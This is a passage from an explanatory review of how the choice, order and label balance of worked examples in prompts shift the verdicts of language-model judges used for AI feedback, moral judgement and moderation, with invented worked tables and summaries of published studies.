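# How the choice, order and labels of worked examples change the verdicts of language-model judges

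## What does a judge do with a principle and a few worked examples?

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that someone has prompted to give a verdict. The verdict may be on another model's reply, a social network post or a person's conduct. The prompt usually contains a principle, which is the rule the judge should apply, and often a few worked examples, which are cases with their verdicts filled in. Researchers call it few-shot prompting when the prompt includes a few examples and zero-shot prompting when it includes none. The model only reads the examples as text before the new case, and they do not change the model itself.

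Designers include examples to show what the principle means in practice, but the examples can change verdicts in ways the designers didn't intend. A judge may approve a case after reading one set of examples and reject it after reading another, or after reading the same set in a different order. This matters most when developers use the verdicts to train other models, because a quirk in one short prompt can then affect a very large amount of training data.

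### AI feedback and its examples

AI feedback means verdicts or preferences from a judge that are used to train another model. It adapts an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, paid workers compare pairs of replies, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to score well with the preference model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, kept this method but replaced the workers with a language model for judging which reply was less harmful.

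In their procedure, the assistant writes two replies to a provocative prompt. The judge receives the conversation, one principle and the two replies as options (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to (A) and (B) as the target for the preference model. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way, and for each one they drew a principle at random from a set of sixteen. One of these is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

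Bai and colleagues placed several worked examples before each question, in the same format. They say that human supervision of harmlessness comes only from the principles and a small number of examples. For a variant in which the judge reasons before it answers, they printed six hand-written examples, four favouring option (B) and two favouring option (A). Only testing can show whether such a split affects the judge's verdicts. If it does, the bias extends through the whole training set, because the judge makes every comparison using a prompt of this kind.

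Later systems differ in how far they rely on examples. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) uses a prompt with four parts (instructions, optional examples, the item to judge and a closing phrase). The researchers picked the examples by hand to cover a range of topics. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) relies on examples more. Its judge answers yes or no to narrow statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology, and each statement has its own few-shot prompt. The researchers tuned these prompts against 518 replies they had labelled by hand. The probability of "yes" is multiplied by a learned weight and goes directly into the reward, with no preference model in between to smooth it out.

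Other judge prompts, such as the one in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), have no place for worked examples. That prompt supplies a constitution and asks for brief reasoning about two replies and a verdict of A, B or tie. Anthropic still has its Claude models use a constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The 2026 constitution explains its reasons at length, whereas the earlier one listed standalone principles. Anthropic's announcement of the new constitution does not describe the prompts used to produce the rankings.

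### A running example

The following prompt is invented, and later sections return to it.

> Principle: It is wrong to deceive people in a way they would object to if they knew the truth. Answer "permissible" or "impermissible".
>
> Case: A seller knows that a car's brakes are failing and tells the buyer that they are sound. Verdict: impermissible
>
> Case: A woman tells her brother that she is busy on Saturday, to hide the surprise party she is planning for him. Verdict: permissible
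>
> Case: A job applicant claims a degree that he never finished. Verdict: impermissible
>
> Case: A poker player bets heavily on a weak hand so that the others will fold. Verdict: permissible
>
> Case: A man asks a friend what she thought of his first novel. She found it dull and tells him that she loved it. Verdict:

The principle does not settle the case of the novel, because the man might be grateful for the lie or might have wanted the truth before sending the book to publishers. The examples give the judge cases to compare it with. The lie is kind, as in the party example, but it is also a false answer to someone who relies on it, as in the car example. Some influence from the examples is therefore legitimate, and is the reason for including them.

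The closest published counterpart is *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), which had four models judge whether chatbot replies respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its few-shot prompt names principles such as dignity and non-discrimination and gives two "aligned" and two "misaligned" examples in alternating order. Each label has one clear and one borderline example.

### From a probability to a verdict

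A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose that after the last "Verdict:" the judge gives "permissible" a probability of 0.54 and "impermissible" 0.18, with the remaining 0.28 spread over other continuations. If we discard the rest and rescale, "permissible" gets 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75 and "impermissible" gets 0.25. The verdict is the more likely word, here "permissible". Designers prefer answers that fit in one token, such as "Yes" and "No" or "1" and "2", because a tokenizer may split a word like "impermissible" into several tokens.

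Log-odds put the same information on a more convenient scale. If p is the probability of "permissible", then

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

For p = 0.75 the odds are 3 to 1, and ln 3 is about 1.10. An even split gives zero, and p = 0.25 gives −1.10. This scale is convenient because we can treat a prompt's lean as a constant added to the log-odds of every case. The same shift can then flip close verdicts without flipping clear ones. If a set of examples pulls towards "impermissible" by 1.5, the novel's log-odds fall from 1.10 to −0.40, a probability of 0.40, and the verdict flips. A case that started at a probability of 0.98 falls only to 0.92 and stays permissible.

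Whether the slide from 0.98 to 0.92 in the clear case matters depends on how training uses the probability. Bai and colleagues found that training on the probabilities, known as soft labels, worked much better than training on choices of 0 or 1. With soft labels, the slide enters the training data even though the verdict hasn't changed. In their reasoning variant, the written reasoning usually committed the judge to one option and drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They then raised values below 40 per cent to 40 and lowered values above 60 per cent to 60. Under that rule a slide between two confident values disappears, while a flip from one confident verdict to the other moves the target from one end of the range to the other.

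Rescaling the probabilities of two answer words to get a verdict hides cases where neither word fits. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a Llama 3 judge had to say whether replies followed given rules, and its probabilities could fluctuate when its only options were "Yes" and "No". Adding a third option, "Irrelevant", drew probability away from both words when the rule did not apply.

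A model can also favor an answer word for reasons unrelated to the case. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent models, varying whether the question asked for approval or opposition and which answer was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the gap between the paired questions was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word accounted for −0.70 of that and its position for −0.21. A judge can therefore favor one answer before it is given any worked examples, so an experiment on examples has to measure change from that baseline.

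### Absolute and pairwise verdicts

In the running prompt, the judge gives an absolute verdict on whether one case is permissible, whereas in Constitutional AI it gives a pairwise verdict on which of two replies is better. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language-model judges, calls these formats point-wise and pair-wise.

A judge can prefer one of two replies without approving of either. One of the six examples in Constitutional AI concerns a question about drugging people. According to its written reasoning, both replies are bad, but the better one at least mentions the law. Pairwise comparison can also force a choice between replies that barely differ in quality. Lee and colleagues had people rate each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe and hard to rank.

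A bias towards one answer is also easier to correct in a pairwise prompt than in an absolute verdict. In a pairwise prompt, "A" only marks a reply's position, so a designer can ask twice with the replies swapped and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. This largely cancels a constant preference for "A". Swapping can't correct an absolute verdict, because "permissible" is itself the moral conclusion. If the examples make the judge favour that word, the judge becomes more lenient. Evidence from pairwise judges therefore transfers only in part to a judge of conduct.

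### What experimenters vary and what they measure

An experimenter can change the choice, order and label balance of the worked examples while keeping the principle and the new case fixed. Choice means which cases appear. For example, a magician could replace the poker player. Order means the sequence of the cases, and label balance means how many have each verdict, which is two and two in the running prompt. An uneven balance may bias the judge towards the more common verdict (majority-label bias), and the order may bias it towards the verdicts nearest the new case (recency bias).

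A designer can change the order of the examples without changing anything else, but the balance of labels is harder to isolate. Going from two permissible examples to three in a set of four requires either replacing a case, which also changes the choice of examples, or giving a case a false label. Random sampling varies choice and balance together. Suppose a designer draws four examples at random from a pool of 100, half of them permissible. There are 3,921,225 possible sets, each with 24 orders, and only 38 per cent of the sets split two and two, so a designer who samples once without checking the labels will probably get an uneven prompt.

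Three measures describe a judge's verdicts. The acceptance rate is the share of new cases that the judge approves. The flip rate is the share whose verdict changes when only the prompt changes. Agreement with people is the share on which the judge's verdict matches a human verdict. Lee and colleagues compute agreement by turning each soft label into a single choice, scoring 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and averaging the scores. On harmlessness, their judge matched people 69.4 per cent of the time with no examples and 72.1 per cent with two.

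The measures can give different results. The table shows one judge's invented verdicts on ten new cases, with the four examples in the running prompt presented in two different orders.

| New case | People | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a dull wedding speech | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Telling a child that the tooth fairy came | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
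| Wearing a wig without mentioning it | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Feinting in a football match | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Denying that one has bought an engagement ring | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Telling a mugger that one's wallet is at home | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Overstating one's salary in a pay negotiation | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
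| Telling a landlord that one's dog is a visitor's | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Selling a copy as an original painting | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Forging a doctor's note | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |

The acceptance rate is 60 per cent in both orders, the same as the human rate. But four out of ten verdicts flip when the order changes, two in each direction, and agreement with people drops from 80 per cent to 60. In general, the change in the acceptance rate equals the share of verdicts that flip towards approval minus the share that flip away from it, and the flip rate is the sum of the two. So if the acceptance rate rises by 30 points, at least 30 per cent of verdicts must have flipped, but many verdicts can also flip without changing the acceptance rate.

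Matching totals can also hide errors when real judges are compared with people. In the zero-shot human-rights test of Raad and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 2,261 of 3,356 replies and the human annotators approved 2,258, but they disagreed on 393. Gemini approved 198 replies that the annotators had rejected and rejected 195 that they had approved. Adding the four examples raised its acceptance rate from 67.4 to 69.1 per cent. The rate for Fanar, a model from Qatar, fell from 94 to 89 per cent, though the samples differed slightly because its safety filter blocked some requests. Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly changed how strict each judge was.

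Raw agreement can overstate how well a judge matches people, because two raters who answered at random would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with zero meaning no better than chance and one meaning perfect agreement. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested a judge of answers to questions about videos, a task with no moral content. With one balanced set of four examples, the judge accepted 55.5 per cent of 200 answers, and people accepted 56.5 per cent. But the judge accepted 40 answers that people rejected and rejected 42 that people accepted, so they agreed on 59 per cent. Chance alone would give about 51 per cent, so kappa is only 0.17.

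Flip rates also need careful reading, because authors use the term for different changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that switching on extended reasoning flipped between 1 and 9 per cent of moral verdicts across five model families. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), trivial edits to accounts of everyday conflicts flipped 7 to 8 per cent of verdicts, and a change of perspective flipped 21 to 27 per cent. Both experiments give a sense of how large flip rates can be in moral cases, though neither tested worked examples.

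An average flip rate can also hide which cases flip. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates for a GPT-4o-mini judge of paired replies, ranging from zero on some knowledge questions to 46 per cent on a coding question. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) therefore also report the boundary mass for moral dilemmas, which is the share of cases whose probability is close to 0.5. A test set full of close cases, such as lies about novels, will show more flips than one full of clear-cut ones, such as forged doctor's notes, even if the examples influence the judge equally strongly.

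People also disagree on those close cases. Raad and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 82 per cent of the replies they cross-checked. Measuring a judge by its agreement with people requires a human verdict worth matching, and for the novel there may not be one. The flip rate can be measured without a human verdict, but it doesn't show whether a changed verdict is an error or a correction.

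## Do verdicts follow the balance of labels among the examples?

Verdicts often follow the balance of labels among the examples, though the effect is strong in some models and barely noticeable in others. Researchers first described it in text classification, where a model sorts texts into categories. The most direct experiment on a judge used answers to questions about videos, and there is even less evidence from moral cases.

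### GPT-3 and the film reviews

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) described majority-label bias in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They had a small version, with 2.7 billion parameters, label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labelled examples in the prompt. They varied the number of positive examples and the order of the four, then counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a test set split equally between positive and negative reviews. The model usually leaned heavily towards the label that was more common in the prompt, but order could override the count. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, nearly 90 per cent of its answers were "Negative".

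A prompt with a single example has only one label, so it is as unbalanced as possible. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy often fell when they went from no examples to one. When the model sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen topics, adding one example lowered its accuracy from 36.0 per cent to 25.9. The researchers attributed such drops to the model repeating the example's label. The model also repeated answers from the examples when it completed factual sentences such as "Obama was born in". It gave one of the four example answers 50.2 per cent of the time, but one of those answers was correct for only 24.7 per cent of the sentences.

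The model's probabilities still separated good reviews from bad. For one prompt that produced too many "Positive" answers, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold for "Positive" from a probability of 0.50 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94 per cent. The prompt and the model's existing bias had together added about 0.75 to the log-odds of "Positive" for every review. Calibration, covered in a later section, is meant to subtract that amount.

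These results are old, and they come from a model that, unlike later ones, was not trained to follow instructions. Size already made a difference in 2021. With five random sets of four film reviews, whose labels the researchers had not balanced, the small GPT-3 averaged 59.1 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 10.2 points, while the version with 175 billion parameters averaged 93.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 3.3. But on a harder task, deciding whether one passage implies another, the large version's standard deviation was still 19.4 points. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a newer family of open models, describes a similar four-example test on film reviews, in which the majority label had less effect on larger models and on those trained to follow instructions.

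### A judge with three approvals out of four

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the same bias affects a judge. A video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, wrote answers to questions about short clips. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "Yes" if the two matched, directly or indirectly, and "No" if they didn't. Its prompt contained four worked examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. They tried four sets of examples, which had one, two, two and three "Yes" verdicts.

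The main comparison used 200 answers from each of two datasets: NExT-QA, whose reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, whose reference answers are mostly single words. The answers stayed identical, so only the judge's examples could change its verdicts. Two people labelled the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85 or 86 per cent, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the rest.

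People accepted 56.5 per cent of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5 per cent of the MSVD-QA answers. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the error counts.

| Dataset | "Yes" verdicts in the four examples | Judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.36 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.17 |
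| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 0.30 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.19 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% | 0.34 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% | 0.21 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% | 0.35 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% | 0.21 |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. With only one "Yes" example, its rate was within 1.5 points of people's on both datasets.

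The jump in approvals hardly affects agreement with people. With three "Yes" examples on NExT-QA, the judge wrongly approved 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, so it agreed with people on 127 of 200, or 63.5 per cent. The two balanced sets gave 59.0 and 65.5 per cent. Agreement changed little because the drop in wrong rejections roughly offset the rise in wrong approvals. A designer who tracked only agreement would miss a rise of about thirty points in leniency. The judge approved 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected, so a developer who used its verdicts to train another model would be approving three quarters of the bad answers.

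A designer who tracked only the acceptance rate would miss changes in individual verdicts. On NExT-QA, the two balanced sets led to almost the same rate, but at least 13 verdicts differed between them, because one set produced seven more wrongful acceptances and six more wrongful rejections than the other. The highest kappa in the table is 0.36, while the two human annotators reached about 0.69 with each other.

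### Does the bias run only one way?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples can inflate a judge's approvals but not deflate them, at least when one to three of every four examples are labelled "Yes". They suggest that the judge already tends to approve, so "Yes" examples strengthen that tendency, while "No" examples first have to cancel it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, shows that judges can be lenient. Fourteen models judging feedback on faulty Python programs accepted over 96 per cent of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of incorrect ones.

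The judge of video answers matched that profile only when it had three "Yes" examples. It then accepted 94 per cent of the NExT-QA answers that people accepted, and rejected 24 per cent of those that people rejected. With balanced examples, it accepted 63 to 68 per cent of the first group and rejected 54 to 62 per cent of the second. Its acceptance rate was slightly below the human one in three of the four balanced results, which gives little support to the idea that the judge already leaned towards "Yes" without the three "Yes" examples.

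The human rate is slightly uncertain because Claude settled disputes between annotators in favour of the more lenient one. If all 30 disputes on NExT-QA had gone the other way, the human rate could have been as low as 41.5 per cent, and the judge would have looked lenient with every set of examples. The comparison between sets isn't affected, because it doesn't use human verdicts.

Equal shifts in both directions could also produce a one-sided result, because a shift in log-odds flips only close verdicts. Suppose three "Yes" examples add 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" for every answer, and three "No" examples subtract 1.5. If a third of the answers start between −1.5 and 0, and almost none between 0 and 1.5, the "Yes" examples flip a third of the verdicts and the "No" examples flip almost none. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the judge's log-odds, so they cannot tell whether the "No" examples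 shifted them equally or not at all. They list this measurement as future work.

The comparison also rests on one skewed set in each direction, and the "Yes" set differs from the others in more than its verdicts. It has two questions about timing and one about causes, while the others have one about timing and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues reply that average scores differ by only about nine points between question types, but that figure is for the questions being judged, so it doesn't show how much the mix of questions among the examples could matter. They also kept the order within each set fixed. If the only "Yes" in the rejecting set came last, recency bias could have offset the three "No" verdicts, much as one final negative review outweighed three positive ones in GPT-3.

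Their prompts with a single example, run on the full test sets, give more evidence on the direction of the effect. On NExT-QA the judge accepted 55.1 per cent of answers with no examples, 61.0 per cent on average with a "Yes" example and 55.9 per cent with a "No" example. This fits inflation only, since the "No" examples did not lower acceptance. On MSVD-QA the corresponding rates were 77.7, 78.4 and 71.0 per cent, so acceptance fell with "No" examples and barely changed with "Yes" examples. Neither result isolates the effect on the judge, because in these tests the examples also reached the video model and influenced how it phrased its answers. Examples with long answers encouraged long answers, which suit NExT-QA's references but not MSVD-QA's.

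Medical images give stronger evidence that the balance of labels can shift verdicts in either direction. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether skin lesions were malignant. They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. They kept the number of examples constant and raised the share with a positive diagnosis. The models' positive answers rose with that share in a nearly straight line, apart from two results where every example was positive. If the balance of labels could only increase positive answers, the line would have been flat where few examples were positive.

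Llama 3.1 8B, which Ahmad and colleagues used as their judge, also does worse on a label when few examples in the prompt have it. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) had the model sort tweets by emotion, using either randomly drawn examples or equal numbers for each emotion. Only 9 per cent of the tweets were optimistic, so random draws contained few optimistic examples or none. They scored the model on that label by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. F1 rose from 0.57 with random draws to 0.62 with equal numbers, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

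*How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tested five open models with eleven mixes of labels, from all "No" to all "Yes" in steps of ten percentage points. On factual yes-or-no questions with fifty examples, Falcon-40B kept its F1 score within 10 per cent of its best in ten of the eleven mixes when the prompt began with an instruction explaining the task, but in only six without the instruction. F1 fell mostly when all or nearly all the labels were the same. A principle is an instruction of this kind, so a judge that has one may depend less on the balance of its examples. But F1, like agreement, can stay the same while the acceptance rate changes.

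Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, ran a much broader study, with 197 two-label tasks, eight examples in each prompt, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. For each task they built sets of examples that favoured one label and sets that favoured the other. On average, the imbalance had little effect until more than 75 per cent of the examples, or at least seven of the eight, shared a label.

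Their way of averaging can hide a steady pull, however. One of their measures is the distance between a model's average probability for a label and an even 0.5. Suppose a model gives "Yes" an average probability of 0.60 after balanced examples, a distance of 0.10. If mildly skewed examples move that by 0.05 in either direction, the averages become 0.65 and 0.55. The distances are 0.15 and 0.05, and their mean is still 0.10. With a pull of 0.20 the averages are 0.80 and 0.40, and the mean distance doubles to 0.20. In general, if b is the lean after balanced examples and s is the pull,

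(|b + s| + |b − s|) / 2 = max(|b|, |s|).

The average stays flat until the pull exceeds the existing lean, and then it rises. A steady pull in both directions would therefore look like the threshold that Reif and Schwartz found. Their data are consistent with verdicts that moved at every step, but don't prove that they did.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the balance of labels can pull verdicts in either direction, and that the visible effect depends on the model's initial verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues found an effect in only one direction, but they tested one judge with two skewed sets of examples. Their result is a good reason to distrust a prompt full of approvals, but it is weak evidence that a prompt full of rejections is safe.

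### Five draws from the same pool

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much results vary when a designer draws different examples. They made five draws from a pool of 35,653 training questions and scored the full test sets with each. They call each score accuracy, but it is the share of answers that the judge accepted.

With one example in the prompt, scores ranged from 53.1 to 71.2 per cent on NExT-QA and from 65.0 to 78.7 per cent on MSVD-QA. In the first draw, adding an example raised the NExT-QA score by 16.1 points over using none, nearly three times the average gain of 5.9 points across all five draws. With so few draws, that average gain is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.126).

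Some of this spread comes from the video model, which also saw the examples. The label doesn't explain most of it either. Two of the single examples had a "No" verdict, yet the scores obtained with them differed by 5.7 points on NExT-QA and 12.0 on MSVD-QA. Those gaps are wider than the average gaps between "Yes" and "No" examples, which were 5.1 and 7.4 points. When only one example is used, the choice of example seems to matter at least as much as its verdict.

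Four examples gave much steadier scores, except for the set with three "Yes" verdicts. The other four draws fell within 4.2 points of one another on NExT-QA and within 2.1 on MSVD-QA. The exception scored 82.2 and 82.7 per cent, 24 and 14 points above the highest of the others. Ordinary variation between draws is therefore unlikely to explain the jump. The balance of verdicts in that set is the most likely cause, but confirming this would require testing several more sets with three "Yes" verdicts and an ordinary mix of questions.

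### Moral and harm verdicts

No published experiment appears to vary the balance of labels among the examples given to a model that judges conduct and report the effect on its verdicts. Reif and Schwartz took their tasks from a suite that includes 25 on toxic language and six on ethics, but they report the effect of imbalance only as an average over all the two-label tasks.

Gupta and colleagues come closest to a test on content moderation. Their third dataset contains tweets about the conspiracy theory that 5G radiation causes COVID-19, and the models labelled each tweet as misinformation, counter-misinformation or irrelevant. With 28 examples in the prompt and an instruction, Falcon-40B stayed within 10 per cent of its best F1 score in only 8 of 15 label mixes. Without an instruction, no mix reliably brought the smaller MPT-7B close to its best score. Both models were much steadier on the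 factual questions. But the tweet task has three labels, and some mixes left out one or two of them, so the difference may be unrelated to harm.

A model's initial preference for one label can outweigh the influence of its examples. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, eight randomly drawn examples and asked it to label tweets as hateful or neutral. It labelled most tweets as hate whichever examples they drew. When they replaced the tweet with random words from the dataset, the model gave "hate" an average probability of 0.95. Random English words produced no such preference, so it came from the vocabulary of the subject. Examples that lowered the log-odds of "hate" by 1.5 would reduce that probability only to 0.81, and the model would still choose "hate". A judge of harmful content may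 have a similar initial preference, and a moderate imbalance of examples towards the other label would then change few of its verdicts.

Recent models' harm verdicts can still change a great deal with the examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares prompts with different kinds of examples on randomly chosen social media posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4 per cent. Replacing "prototypical" examples with "contextual" ones raised Llama 4's flagging rate from 23.1 to 49.2 per cent, about as large a shift as in the video judge. Gemini 3.5's rate stayed below 6 per cent throughout. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label balance, so it shows only that examples can cause shifts of this size in moderation.

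For moral choices, the only related figures measure accuracy. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models predicted which patient a particular person would choose for a transplant, after reading 20 of that person's earlier choices. When the models had to pick a patient, the examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 58.5 to 64.2 per cent and left Gemini 1.5 Pro's at about 64. Examples can influence verdicts even when accuracy stays flat, as the video judge showed.

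Anyone building a judge of conduct may need to check the balance of verdicts within groups of people as well as over the whole prompt. Xu and colleagues also varied the balance within groups of patients, giving one group a larger share of positive examples than the other. The models then predicted more disease for new patients in that group. The gap reached about 30 points between patients with light and dark skin, which the models recognised easily, and about 10 points between men and women on chest X-rays, which the models were poor at telling apart.

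The running prompt has the same hidden imbalance. It has two permissible and two impermissible verdicts, but the impermissible cases are lies told to close a sale or win a job, while the permissible ones are deceptions at a party and a poker table. If a judge responds to groups of cases as the medical models did, it could become stricter about all deception in business and more lenient about the rest, while its overall acceptance rate stayed the same.

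## Does the order of the examples change the verdict?

Reordering the examples can change a model's answers about as much as replacing them, at least when the task is to sort texts or solve problems. One cause is recency bias, a tendency to favour the verdicts of the examples nearest the new case. No published experiment appears to have reordered the worked examples given to a model that judges conduct. The evidence on moral verdicts is therefore indirect, and comes from people and from models that read two options in different orders.

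### Six patterns in the running prompt

The running prompt lists the car, the party, the degree and the poker game in that order, so its verdicts alternate and the last one is "permissible". Four cases have 24 possible orders but only six patterns of verdicts, because swapping the two permissible cases, or the two impermissible ones, doesn't change the pattern.

Suppose each example pulls the log-odds towards its own verdict, and later examples pull harder: 0.2 for the first, then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose also that the novel would have log-odds of 0.70 without any pull. These numbers are invented. With the examples in their original order, they give the novel log-odds of 1.10, the same as before. In the table, P means permissible and I means impermissible.

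| Verdicts in order | Net pull | Log-odds for the novel | Probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I I P P | +0.8 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| I P I P (original) | +0.4 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| P I I P | +0.2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| I P P I | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| P I P I | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| P P I I | −0.8 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

The verdict flips only in the last row, where the party and the poker game come first and the two impermissible cases come last. Every row has two examples of each verdict, so a balanced prompt can still favor one verdict. Alternating the verdicts, as Raad and colleagues did in their human-rights prompt, halves the largest pull toward one verdict in this table but can't remove it, because one verdict has to come last.

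### The 24 orders in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues found that the small GPT-3 heavily favoured "Negative" when two positive film reviews came first and two negative ones last. They also tried every order of the four reviews in each of ten sets. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 93.4 per cent.

The same model showed recency bias when it completed factual sentences. Zhao and colleagues gave it four examples and compared how often it repeated each example's answer with how often that answer was correct. It overused the answers from the first two examples by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those from the last two by 14.3 and 16.1.

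Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, ran all 24 orders of one balanced set of four film reviews through several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85 per cent accuracy and others about 50 per cent. Accuracy varied less with order in larger models, but only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points when the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

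An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy in the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent in the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy in two sizes of GPT-3 and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.05). Their rankings of the six label patterns were just as inconsistent across models.

Recency bias can still explain that inconsistency, because two models can both have it and do best with opposite orders. The same pattern should shift both models' answers in the same direction, but the effect on accuracy also depends on which answer each model already gives too often. If a model gives "Positive" too often, ending the prompt with two negative reviews corrects it, while the same ending makes a model that gives "Negative" too often less accurate. Lu and colleagues' error analysis fits this account,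 since most of the failing prompts produced far too many answers of one kind.

They used that finding to choose better orders without labelled data. They had the model write its own test sentences, then kept the orders that led it to use the labels most evenly. On average, accuracy was 13 per cent higher than with an average order. The method suits tasks whose labels are about equally common. It is riskier for a judge of conduct, because nobody knows beforehand what share of cases deserves approval, and choosing an order that leads the judge to approve half of them would partly impose that rate.

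### Order compared with choice

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of example order and example choice in 15 newer models. The models range from half a billion parameters to Gemma 3 27B and include OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. None of the seven datasets involves moral questions. Four involve sorting news or encyclopedia entries, one contains multiple-choice exam questions, and two contain maths problems. For each model and dataset, they made ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test items.

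This gives a ten-by-ten grid for each model and dataset. If a(i, j) is the accuracy with set i in order j, M is the number of sets and P the number of orders, then

order sensitivity = (1/M) × Σᵢ SD[ a(i, 1), …, a(i, P) ]

choice sensitivity = (1/P) × Σⱼ SD[ a(1, j), …, a(M, j) ]

where SD is the standard deviation. Order sensitivity is the typical spread when the same examples change places. Choice sensitivity is the typical spread when different examples stand in the same arrangement. To make arrangements comparable across sets, Li and colleagues first sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten shuffles to every sorted set.

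Sensitivity to the order of the examples averaged 0.0197 and sensitivity to their choice averaged 0.0225, or about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Sensitivity to choice was 14 per cent higher overall, 9 per cent higher on the classification and exam datasets, and 46 per cent higher on the maths problems.

GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to the order of the examples (0.0234) than to the choice of examples (0.0198). The difference comes from three datasets, two on topic sorting and one on maths. On the other four, the two sensitivities differed by no more than 0.002. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 27B was 67 per cent more sensitive to choice than to order. The evidence that order and choice generally have similar effects is stronger than the evidence for ranking them for any particular model.

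The design also leaves out the effect of changing the label balance. The classification tasks used twice as many examples as labels, apparently two for each label. Replacing one set with another therefore changed the cases but not the balance. Random draws usually change both, so the choice of examples probably matters more in practice than these figures show.

The averages also hide some very unstable combinations of model and task. Llama 3.1 8B, which Ahmad and colleagues used as their judge, had an order sensitivity of about 0.01 when it sorted news into four topics and 0.088 when it sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen. Its accuracy on the encyclopedia entries averaged 32.6 per cent over 128 random orders, but was 63.7 per cent with the order that had done best on a separate labelled set.

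In classification, Li and colleagues came within 2 per cent of the best possible accuracy by trying 16 to 32 orders of the examples, and they needed only about 250 labelled cases to choose between them. But an order that worked well on one maths dataset did no better than a random order on the other. Someone designing a moral judge would therefore need labelled cases like those it will judge, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest repeating the search for every new model.

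Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-3 relied too much on late examples, although Li and colleagues cite them as saying it relied too much on early ones.

### Flips that accuracy hides

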